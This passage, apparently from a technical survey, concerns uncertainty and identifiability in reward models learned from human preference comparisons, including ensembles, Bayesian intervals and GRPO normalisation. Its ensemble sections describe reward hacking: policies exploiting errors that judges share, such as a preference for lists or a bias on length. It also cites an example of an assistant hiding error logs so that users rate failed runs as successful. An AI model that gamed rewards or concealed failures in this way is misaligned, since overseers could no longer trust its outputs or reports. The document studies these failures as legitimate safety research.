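Full training runs gave smaller gains. The new version picked the preferred response about as often as the ordinary one, 51.6% of the time against 51.1%. When the researchers weighted cases by willingness to pay, it scored 56.7% against 52.8%. It did worse on differences of style, as expected, because the method gives them less weight. On Arena-Hard, it beat GPT-4 in 5.9% of comparisons, against 3.8% for the ordinary version. Both rates are low, so the difference comes from a fairly small number of prompts.

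The gain was larger in a simulation where another reward model supplied the exact size of every gap. The average reward was 50% higher than with ordinary direct preference optimization. Human estimates are much noisier, so this figure is closer to an upper limit.

Quasi-linear utility is a reasonable approximation for small sums but a poor one for large ones. Suppose a person has 100 dollars to spend, and their utility from money is its logarithm. They would pay about 63 dollars for a gain of 1 unit of utility and 86 dollars for a gain of 2, so the second gain would look only 1.4 times as large as the first when it is actually twice as large. For gains a hundred times smaller, they would pay 1.00 and 1.98 dollars, which is almost exactly in proportion. Someone paying to avoid a serious medical error might reach the limit of their budget.

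People also tend to say they would pay more than they actually would. This doesn't change the trade-offs if they exaggerate every amount by the same factor, but if they exaggerate most on questions about safety, the language model will give safety more weight than their real choices would justify.

### Gambles between improvements

Lotteries provide a common unit without money. Suppose a person is indifferent between fixing a typo for certain and having a 1% chance of fixing a dangerous error about a dose. If the person follows expected utility theory, then

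$$1\times\Delta_{\text{typo}}=0.01\times\Delta_{\text{dose}},$$

so correcting the dose is worth 100 times as much as correcting the typo. Whitfill and Slocum mention lotteries as future work.

A developer could find the point of indifference with ordinary choices, by varying the probability until the annotator picks each option half the time. If the noise is symmetric, a 50% share means the two options have equal expected utility, whatever the size of the noise or the shape of the link function. This doesn't contradict the theorem on trade-offs, because the theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, while in a lottery the annotator compares improvements to different prompts.

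Estimates from lotteries depend on how people treat risk. Many people give small probabilities too much weight. If someone treats a 1% chance as if it were 5%, the dose correction is worth only 20 times as much to them as the typo correction. Using moderate probabilities and a chain of increasingly important improvements would reduce this error. People may also dislike risk in itself. Under expected utility theory, the measured utilities already include that dislike, and a developer needs it included when choosing between language models that respond at random. Someone measuring how much good a response does may want to exclude it.

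### Comparing one person with another

Neither lotteries nor payments establish whether one person cares more than another. If we multiplied all of one person's utilities by ten, that person would still make the same choices between lotteries. With payments, a rich annotator may offer five times as much as a poor one for an improvement that matters equally to both.

Whitfill and Slocum partly avoid the issue because in their theory the goal is to satisfy a single preference, the developer's. Their data still come from five people, so they divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth and in how people use the scale, but it also removes any real difference in how much they care about the responses they judged.

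Echenique and colleagues present response times as a way around Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule based only on people's rankings can satisfy a few basic fairness and efficiency conditions. If utilities are comparable between people, a developer can avoid the theorem by averaging them. The drift-diffusion model makes them comparable by assuming that everyone has the same boundary and the same noise per second. But a developer can't tell from choices and response times whether equal drifts mean equal benefits to two people.

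The choice of a common unit can decide which response wins. In the earlier example, rescaling everyone's preferences to the same overall size favoured the response that hurts the 30% minority. Some developers may prefer this rescaling because it seems fairer to give each person equal influence, but the result no longer estimates the average benefit.

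## What the learner itself does not know

Annotators disagree with each other and make noisy choices, and unlimited labels would not change either fact. A reward model can also be uncertain because it was trained on too few labels. This is epistemic uncertainty, and most reward models that report an uncertainty are designed to measure it. It shrinks with more labels, but only for quantities the labels identify.

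### Two predictions of 50%

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels on one pair of responses, split evenly, and no labels on another pair. For both pairs, the sensible prediction is a 50% chance that an annotator chooses response 1. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who would choose response 1, and suppose the developer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ as equally likely. The 95% interval for $p$ is then 49% to 51% for the first pair and 2.5% to 97.5% for the second.

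The next label is equally unpredictable in both cases, but for different reasons. If $Y$ is 1 when an annotator chooses response 1 and 0 otherwise, its variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]+\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The first part is the variation in choices that would remain if we knew $p$, and the second is our ignorance of $p$.

| Pair | Prediction | Variance from choices | Variance from ignorance | Total |
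|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 labels, split evenly | 50% | 0.25 | 0.000025 | 0.25 |
| No labels | 50% | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 |

One more label would barely change the prediction for the first pair, but it would move the prediction for the second to 67% or 33%, depending on the label. A developer choosing what to label next should therefore pick the second pair.

Hahami and colleagues argue that a reward model should output a distribution over rewards instead of a single score. A developer who follows this advice still has to decide whether the distribution describes how people's rewards vary or the learner's ignorance. In the first case it should keep its width as the data grow, and in the second it should narrow.

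### Curvature, posteriors and ensembles

The simplest way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to look at how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. For $n$ labels on one pair under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-likelihood has curvature $-n\,p(1-p)$ as a function of the reward gap, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} .$$

This gives the earlier standard error of 0.23 for 100 labels. With a 73.1% share, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.56 to 1.44.

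A Bayesian analysis multiplies the likelihood by a prior to get a posterior distribution. The exact posterior is out of reach for a large neural network, so researchers often freeze the language model and treat only the last linear layer as uncertain. The reward is then $\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the list of features that the language model computes for a response. If each weight in $\theta$ has a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$, the Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred at its peak. The inverse of its covariance matrix is

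$$H=\lambda I+\sum w\,(z_c-z_r)(z_c-z_r)^\top ,$$

where the sum runs over all labels, $z_c$ and $z_r$ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and $w=\sigma'(\theta^\top(z_c-z_r))$. The standard deviation of a response's reward is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$. Only differences between compared responses enter the sum. If compared responses never differ in some direction, the labels add nothing to $H$ there, and the variance stays at $1/\lambda$, its value in the prior.

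An ensemble avoids these calculations by using the standard deviation of its members' scores as the uncertainty. The members are trained with different random seeds, and sometimes on different samples of the data. To save computation, they often share one language model and differ only in a small trained part.

### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

Most researchers pick one of these methods without testing it against the others. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four:

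| Method | What varies | What the developer trains |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Several small networks on top of one language model | The small networks only |
| Ensemble of adapters | Several sets of low-rank changes to the language model's weights | The changes and a linear layer for each |
| Dropout | Random parts of the last layer, switched off at each prediction | A policy, by direct preference optimization |
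| Bayesian linear layer | Weights drawn from the Laplace approximation | The linear layer only |

The researchers trained reward models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. They started from either general Qwen3 language models or Skywork models that other researchers had fine-tuned on 26 million preference pairs.

Each method gives every response a reward interval. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident when the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the numbers of each that are confident. The main score is

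$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

A model that is right on 80 of 100 comparisons, and is confident on 60 of those 80 and on 5 of its 20 errors, scores $60/84-5/36=0.58$.

The Bayesian linear layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model was already a reward model, and did worse than the other two methods when it was a general one. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

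*RewardUQ* also checked calibration, for example whether people prefer response 1 about 70% of the time when the model predicts 70%. For the two model sizes it examined closely, the predictions were off by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the bounds on the win probability by less than 1. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the measure penalises bounds only for being too narrow, so bounds of 0% and 100% would have had no error. The main score does penalise such caution, since a model that is never confident scores zero. Neither the calibration checks nor the main score tests whether the uncertainty estimates prevent reward hacking, which *RewardUQ* leaves to others.

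The comparison assumes, as *RewardUQ* does, the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has one fixed reward and only the label is random. Any spread in the reward then reflects the learner's ignorance, which enough labels would remove. If people's rewards differ, the interval still shrinks, but around the wrong number. In the earlier population, where 70% of people gain 1 from response 1 and 30% lose 10, a million labels would give a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.051 for the gap, although the average gap is −2.3.

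### When the interval stops shrinking

Labels on a pair identify the ratio of the reward gap to the noise, $\phi=\Delta/s$, but not the gap itself. Every combination of gap and noise with the same ratio has the same likelihood, so the likelihood is flat along that line. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(\phi,s\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;L(\phi)\,p(\phi)\,p(s\mid\phi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(s\mid\phi,\text{data})=p(s\mid\phi).$$

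The labels update our beliefs about the ratio. For any given value of the ratio, they leave our beliefs about the noise unchanged. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) states this result for any model in which the data depend on only some of the parameters.

Suppose 73.1% of annotators prefer response 1, so the ratio is 1. The developer doesn't know the noise but thinks it is probably near 1, and describes this with a log-normal prior with median 1 and a log standard deviation of 0.5, independent of the ratio. When the ratio is known to be 1, the gap equals the noise, and its 95% interval is

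$$e^{-1.96\times0.5}=0.38\quad\text{to}\quad e^{1.96\times0.5}=2.66 .$$

The next table shows roughly how the intervals change on the way there.

| Labels | 95% interval for the ratio | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 to 1.44 | 0.34 to 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0.37 to 2.67 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.38 to 2.66 |

The first 100 labels provide nearly all the information about the gap that comparisons can give. After that, the interval for the gap just reflects the prior on the noise. A developer whose prior had a log standard deviation of 1 would get an interval of 0.14 to 7.10 from the same labels, and comparisons could not show which developer was right.

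Data can still change beliefs about an unidentified quantity. Suppose the developer instead has independent priors for the gap and the noise, both log-normal with median 1 and log standard deviation 0.5. Learning that the ratio is 1 narrows the interval for the gap to between 0.50 and 2.00, because a very large gap would need equally large noise, and the prior makes that combination unlikely. If 95.3% of annotators had preferred response 1, the ratio would be 3, and the developer's best guess would be a gap of 1.73 and noise of 0.58. The labels would have changed the estimate of the noise, but the prior would have determined how much of the higher ratio to attribute to a larger gap and how much to lower noise.

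*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) describes cases in which a prior makes a parameter identified in the Bayesian sense when it isn't identified in the ordinary sense. These results are a fair objection to the claim that the posterior for such a parameter only repeats the prior. But the posterior still depends on the prior, and a developer who reports only the posterior hides that dependence.

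Gustafson gives an example in which the support for an assumption comes from the prior. In a survey of 787 people, 52 tested positive for HIV, 699 tested negative and 36 results were missing. If we take these frequencies as exact and assume nothing about the missing results, the share of people with HIV could be anything from 6.6% to 11.2%, and surveying more people in the same way wouldn't narrow the range to a single value. If results go missing at random, the estimate is 6.9%. A Bayesian comparison of the two models favours the missing-at-random assumption by 3.7 to 1, although the data can't test it. The ratio comes from the models' different priors on the share of results that would be missing. The missing-at-random model's prior gave every share equal weight, while the other model's prior gave much more weight to shares near one half than to very small ones, so the second model fitted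 worse when only 5% were missing. Someone who compares Bayesian reward models by their overall fit could mistake a difference in priors for evidence in the same way.

Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, recommend reporting the identified set and the conditional prior next to any Bayesian interval. They show that in large samples the usual Bayesian interval leaves out part of the identified set. In the example above, the identified set for the gap contains every positive number, and the 95% interval leaves out nearly all of them.

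### Why ensemble members agree

An ensemble has no explicit prior, so the source of its uncertainty is harder to see. Training adjusts a reward model's weights to lower the loss. The loss is flat along an unidentified direction, so the labels do not move the weights along it. Their final position in that direction depends on their starting values and any extra penalties.

Pairwise preferences do not determine the constant that can be added to all the rewards for one prompt. If each ensemble member has a separate parameter for this constant, the spread between their values for it after unlimited labels depends entirely on how the developer trains the members.

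| Training recipe | Standard deviation of the constant across members |
|---|---|
| All members start from the same value | 0 |
| Starting values have a standard deviation of 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any starting values, with a penalty that pulls rewards towards zero | 0 |

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, use a penalty of this kind. They add a small multiple of

$$\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

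to the loss for each pair. If the gap between two responses is 1, every member then learns rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. There is a good reason to do this, since the median or minimum of several scores means little if each member has its own zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty in its ensembles and warns that without it the free constants could inflate the standard deviations. But the agreement that results is a convention. All the members could give a response a reward of 0.5 when both responses to the prompt were terrible.

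Architecture has the same effect on the unit of reward. Every member of a Bradley–Terry ensemble fixes the noise at 1, so with enough labels they all estimate the same gap of 1 in the earlier example. From the same data, the Bayesian developer who treats the noise as unknown reports a range of 0.38 to 2.66.

Ensemble members can also share an error about quality itself. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score that judge $j$ gives a response as

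$$r_j=q+b_j+e_j ,$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b_j$ is the judge's constant for the prompt and $e_j$ is an error that depends on the response. Add any amount $h$ to the quality of a response and subtract $h$ from every judge's error, and all the scores stay the same. So if five judges all score an answer one point higher when it contains a bulleted list, lists may improve the answer by one point, or all five judges may overrate lists by one point. Disagreement between the judges is zero either way. To distinguish these cases, the developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer, or a further assumption.

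Averaging doesn't remove a shared error. If the errors of $J$ judges have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}.$$

Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four real judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate is uncertain because they measured errors against another learned model, and they prove that independent noise in such a reference model is indistinguishable from an error that all the judges share. The panel may therefore have been more diverse than the estimate suggests.

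### Ensembles and reward over-optimization

Research on language models has tested ensembles mainly as a defence against reward hacking, often called reward over-optimization. The early results conflicted. As Afrin and Shihab recount, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that choosing labels by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and that the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. They suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they shared the same pretrained language model. A year later, Thomas Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles were effective against reward hacking, though their experiments used synthetic labels.

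Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on comparisons like those in the training data. But given 16 new answers to a prompt, two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first more than half the time.

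Ensembles of five reward models helped, and they helped more when the models were pretrained differently. One test on summaries used a reward model to pick the best of several candidates, then used a larger reward model to compare that pick with an ordinary output.

| Reward model used to pick the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
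| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Even the most diverse ensembles failed when all the members made the same mistake. On a task about helpful conversation, about 8% of the answers in the preference data had a list format. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, and became short and vague when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves to responses far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Unlike the free constant, these errors come partly from a shortage of data, since annotators could compare answers with and without lists. But the ensemble members disagreed too little to show that these comparisons were needed.

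In the latest results, published in August 2026, Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems. They tested every combination of five judges, from single judges to all five. On the 120 problems kept for testing, the panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overrated its chosen answers less than a single judge did. Choosing answers by the five judges' average score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32.

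Penalising disagreement between the judges brought the figure to 10.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment used one weak model and one type of problem, so it can't show how well the penalty works elsewhere. But the algebra predicts this result if most of the damage comes from errors the judges share.

### Learning uncertainty from pairs of answers

If disagreement between models can't be trusted, a developer could instead try to learn from data how wrong the predictions are. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, show that this is possible when the data includes two independent answers to each question. They start with a model that predicts a coin will land heads 50% of the time. The coin may be fair, or the model may be unable to distinguish coins biased towards heads from coins biased towards tails. In one of their examples, an ensemble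 trained on plenty of data converged to a confident but wrong answer because none of its members could represent the true pattern.

A single label per comparison can't separate the two explanations. Suppose a reward model predicts 50% for a large group of comparisons that it can't distinguish. In one case, annotators are evenly split on each comparison. In the other, 90% prefer response 1 on half of the comparisons and 10% prefer it on the other half. Single labels split evenly across the group in both cases. Labels from two randomly chosen annotators per comparison would separate the cases, because the annotators would agree more often in the second.

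| True shares within the group | One label: response 1 wins | Two labels: annotators agree | Variance of the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every comparison | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% on half, 10% on half | 50% | 82% | 0.16 |

About ten comparisons, each labeled by two people, would be enough to separate these agreement rates by two standard errors. The calculation is similar to the one for repeated labels from one annotator, except that the labels come from different people and the variance is between comparisons instead of between people.

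Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict both answers, letting it see the first before it predicts the second. A model that already knows the true share gains nothing from looking. If $\hat p(y)$ is the predicted probability of answer $y$, and $\hat p(y\mid y)$ is the probability after seeing one person give that answer, the estimated variance of the true share is

$$\hat p(y)\,\big(\hat p(y\mid y)-\hat p(y)\big).$$

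In the second world, seeing one vote for response 1 raises the prediction from 50% to 82%, and the formula gives $0.5\times(0.82-0.5)=0.16$, the correct variance. The paper proves that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, its mean and variance are right on average over each group of questions that it can't tell apart, a property called second-order calibration. The paper's tests used ambiguous images, synthetic text and navigation tasks. The proof also applies to preference labels, as long as the two annotators are independent draws from the same population.

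*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of answers. Two answers per question give the mean and variance of the true share within a group, and $k$ answers give its first $k$ moments. The error in the estimated distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The method can also correct an already trained model, because it needs only the groups of questions that receive the same prediction.

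That makes it possible to audit an existing ensemble. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) works out how much data such an audit needs. Suppose an ensemble reports a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01 for some group of comparisons, and both annotators choose response 1 on 33% of them. The average squared share is then 0.33, so the true variance is $0.33-0.5^2=0.08$, eight times the reported value, and the audit corrects the report to 0.08. The paper's method first adds a little random noise to the ensemble's outputs, which makes the relationship between reported and true values smooth enough to estimate. With $n$ questions answered twice, the audit's error then shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the paper proves that no method can do better than $1/\sqrt n$.

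A weaker check needs only single labels. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among the cases where it reports a given distribution for the probability, the outcome's frequency equals that distribution's mean. The check can detect a model whose predictions are too high whenever it reports a large variance, but it can't show that the variance is right. The ensemble that reported a variance of 0.01 would pass, because response 1 wins half the time.

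### Intervals for win probabilities

All these methods estimate uncertainty about the share of people who would choose one response over another, and comparisons can identify that share. This is the best reply to the doubts about reward uncertainty. The level and unit of reward may be arbitrary, but a win probability isn't, and if the Bradley–Terry model holds, neither is a reward gap measured in units of noise. If 73 of 100 randomly chosen annotators prefer response 1, the 95% interval for its win probability is about 64% to 82%, regardless of any assumptions about utility.

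To benefit from this, the developer has to calculate the uncertainty of the difference between two rewards, not of each reward separately. *RewardUQ* bounds the win probability by combining the top of one response's interval with the bottom of the other's. Suppose a linear reward model has two features. One depends only on the prompt and equals 1 for both responses, and the other is 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. Unlimited labels show that the second feature's weight is 1, so response 1 wins 73.1% of the time. The first feature's weight keeps its prior, with a standard deviation of 1, and so each reward has a standard deviation of 1 too. With intervals of two standard deviations either side, the combined bounds on the win probability run from 4.7% to 99.3%. The direct formula for the difference,

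$$\sqrt{(z_1-z_2)^\top H^{-1}(z_1-z_2)},$$

gives zero, because the prompt's feature cancels. An ensemble can make the same correction by subtracting the two scores within each member before taking the standard deviation.

The accuracy of such intervals also depends on the model that links one comparison to another. Hardly any pair has 100 labels, so a reward model has to pool similar pairs, and its interval can be narrow and wrong if it treats different pairs as alike. Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer with a separate set of comparisons labelled twice can build valid and informative intervals for win probabilities even from a badly calibrated model, without assuming anything about the form of people's preferences. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible in general with one label per comparison. The new comparisons must come from the same source as those in the separate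 set. Reinforcement learning changes the responses that the policy produces, so a developer would need to keep collecting comparisons labelled twice during training.

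## Which decisions depend on what comparisons leave open

Comparisons identify win probabilities, and for some decisions a developer needs nothing more. Other decisions change with the unit of reward, the noise or the correlations between responses, which the labels leave open. A simple test separates the two. Let $\theta$ be a model of people's rewards and choices, $P_\theta$ the distribution of labels it implies, and $d(\theta)$ the decision that a developer's rule produces if $\theta$ is true. The data justify the rule only if

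$$P_\theta=P_{\theta'}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d(\theta)=d(\theta').$$

The test requires all observationally equivalent models to lead to the same decision. If two of them lead to different decisions, the choice between those decisions comes from a convention or a prior, not from the labels. A rule can pass the test without being good, since always picking the shorter response gives the same decision under every model.

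### How much ambiguity a decision tolerates

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, developed a version of this test for agents that act over many steps. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward function $R$ into data, and an application as a function $g$ that turns $R$ into the output the developer wants, such as a policy. If $f(R)=f(R')$ always implies $g(R)=g(R')$, the ambiguity in the data doesn't affect the application's output.

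Some applications tolerate much more ambiguity about the reward than others. Tripling every reward doesn't change the behavior of an agent that always takes the best action, but it makes an agent that only tends to take better actions choose the best ones more often. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between whole courses of action determine their total rewards up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. They conclude that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless if the developer only wants that policy.

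Their proof assumes that choices are noisy and follow the logistic formula with the same scale everywhere, and they acknowledge that the conclusion relies heavily on this assumption. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of rewards, which isn't enough in environments that involve chance. Whitfill and Slocum found something similar for trade-offs between prompts.

People also have to see what they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. A user who takes a clean log as a sign of success will prefer the run with hidden errors. Someone who cares only about clean logs could give the same labels, but the best policy for that person is different. The paper shows that if the developer knows what people believe about the parts they can't see, comparisons sometimes determine the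 reward up to a constant. In other realistic cases, too many possible rewards still fit the comparisons.

### The same two responses in another unit

Suppose a Gaussian reward model gives response A a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and response B a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The developer subtracts the standard deviation from the mean and picks the response with the higher result. The table shows how tripling all four numbers affects this decision and two others.

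| | Original numbers | Tripled numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A: mean, deviation | 2, 1 | 6, 3 |
| B: mean, deviation | 1.5, 0.2 | 4.5, 0.6 |
| Share of people choosing A | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Mean minus deviation, A and B | 1 and 1.3 | 3 and 3.9 |
| Response picked | B | B |
| Deviation above 1.5, so ask a human | Neither | A |
| Odds of A over B after training | 1.65 | 4.48 |

The pick stays the same because both scores triple. This favors pessimistic selection by a lower limit, as in the method of Liu and colleagues. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses another pessimistic way of choosing among $N$ responses. Using a score that subtracts a multiple of the *variance* can lead to a different pick, as the earlier example with halved numbers showed.

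The rule for asking a human fails because the developer would ask about neither response in one unit and about A in the other, although the labels are the same. Ranking the deviations avoids this problem if every prompt uses the same unit. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports accuracy on the half of its samples with the lowest uncertainty, and tripling every deviation would leave that half unchanged. If the unit can differ between prompts, doubling the rewards and noise for medical prompts alone could move medical responses out of that half.

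Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by the overlap between reward distributions, which also stays the same when all the rewards triple. In their reinforcement learning experiment, penalising overlap led to a higher win rate than penalising the standard deviation. The effect of a fixed penalty on overlap still depends on the unit of reward, because tripling the rewards makes the penalty a third as large relative to them.

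Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, measure uncertainty about pairs instead, so the free constant cancels. Their model predicts the difference between two rewards, and its uncertainty grows as a pair becomes less like the training data. Pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and stronger judge.

On RewardBench, sending 24% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 90.6%, while sending the same number at random raised it to 88.2%. On the harder RM-Bench, sending 44% raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% at random. Gains in the trained policy were smaller. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge received the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it received about as many random pairs. Most questions in these benchmarks have a right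 answer, so the results show that the method finds the reward model's mistakes, but they provide little evidence about questions on which people disagree.

### Averages across prompts and a fixed penalty

Comparing models by their average reward works if all prompts share one unit, but can be unreliable if each prompt can have its own. Suppose two language models answer the same two questions. Model 1's answer scores 1 higher on a cooking question and 0.6 lower on a medical one, so it leads by 0.2 on average. If we double the rewards and the noise for the medical question, the choice probabilities stay the same, but model 1 now trails by 0.1. If one model gave the better answer to both questions, no change of units could reverse the comparison. If the models answer different questions, the free constant for each prompt also affects the difference between their averages, which makes the comparison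 even less meaningful.

In policy training, the last row of the table follows from the formula for the best policy. If the starting model produces A and B equally often and the penalty strength is 1, the trained policy's odds of A over B are $e^{0.5}=1.65$ with the original means and $e^{1.5}=4.48$ with the tripled ones. The policy gives A 62% of the time in one case and 82% in the other. Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap, $s$ for the noise scale and $\lambda$ for the penalty strength. The log-odds that training adds are

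$$\frac{\Delta}{\lambda}=\frac{\Delta}{s}\times\frac{s}{\lambda}.$$

The labels identify $\Delta/s$, but the developer has to choose $s/\lambda$. A penalty of 1 has no fixed meaning until the noise has a unit.

### Reversing the choice within a prompt

Tripling multiplies every deviation by the same factor, but comparisons also leave open which response has the larger one. Write a person's rewards for A and B as $2+e_A$ and $1.5+e_B$, where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are independent with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. Now subtract $e_A+e_B$ from all of that person's rewards for the prompt. The rewards become

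$$2-e_B\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.5-e_A ,$$

so A has the standard deviation of 0.2 and B has the standard deviation of 1. Mean minus deviation is now 1.8 for A and 0.5 for B, and the developer picks A instead of B.

Everyone makes the same choices under both accounts. Someone with $e_A=1$ and $e_B=0.2$ has rewards of 3 and 1.7 in the original account and 1.8 and 0.5 in the new one, a gap of 1.3 either way. Three-way choices and repeated questions can't distinguish the accounts either, but labels such as "acceptable" and "excellent" can. Fang and colleagues were using a model trained with such labels when they found that penalising the deviation led to better picks.

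Letting the correlation between the rewards vary has the same effect. If both responses have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the correlation is −0.44, 68.8% of people still choose A. But A now scores 1.4 and B scores 0.9, so the developer again picks A.

With comparisons alone, a developer can still be pessimistic about the *gap*. Suppose B is the current response, and the developer will replace it with A only if the mean gap exceeds one standard deviation of the gap. If gaps are normal, this happens exactly when more than 84% of people choose A, so the labels determine the decision. The rule needs a default, however, because when 68.8% choose A, the developer keeps whichever response is current.

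### Averaging, personalising or asking again

If a developer sees a large deviation and few people have judged the pair, it makes sense to ask more people. If many people have judged it and the vote is still evenly split, the developer can either average over the disagreement or personalise the language model. The right choice depends on how much of the disagreement is persistent, which these labels don't show.

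When preferences split evenly between two responses, either response will suit people half the time. Personalising could raise this to 100% if people fall into two camps with stable preferences, but wouldn't raise it at all if everyone wavers between the two. A developer who can personalise at almost no cost might as well do so. Otherwise, it is probably cheaper to ask some annotators the same questions again first.

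Labels can sometimes show that a single score per response is inadequate. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted with equal weight on each pair gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair.

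Dong (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, proves that a reward model's avoidable loss has two parts. A richer representation of the responses reduces one part, because the model can tell more responses apart, but increases the other, because the model then faces more comparisons that no single score can fit. A larger reward model therefore can't remove this kind of disagreement. But the cycle doesn't show that personalising would help, since the same shares would arise if every annotator picked one of the three rankings at random each time.

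### Is a conventional unit good enough?

If only one unit is unknown, developers can choose it by convention, limit how far the policy drifts, and adjust the settings until the results look good, as Kallus showed with a fixed limit on drift. Lambert describes research on how to use a "KL budget" (KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of drift). When people compare the finished models, their verdicts also add information that the original labels lacked. But a developer can't tune a separate unit for every prompt this way.

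A developer with a KL budget should measure the policy's drift directly, because neither the coefficient in direct preference optimization (DPO) nor the loss curve reliably indicates it. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) points out that this coefficient is the ratio $\lambda/s$, with $s$ set to 1 by convention. A smaller coefficient should let the policy drift further. When Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, the drift per token rose from 0.54 to 0.83 as the coefficient fell from 0.01 to 0.002. At much smaller values, however, the policy barely moved, because the coefficient also multiplies the gradient and training effectively stops near the start. Adaptive optimisers partly hide this effect. Some runs with nearly identical loss curves differed severalfold in drift.

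Limiting drift also does not correct errors in the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge because it only limits the damage those errors can do.

A better version of the reply uses normalisation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to a prompt and trains on

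$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)} .$$

Subtracting the mean removes the prompt's free constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes its unit, so these training signals pass the invariance test for both. They do so by giving every prompt about the same influence, whether its responses differ by a typo or by a dangerous dose. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses, the signal keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

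In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. Their explanation is that when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, the division magnifies the reward model's errors until those errors count as much as real differences on other prompts. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

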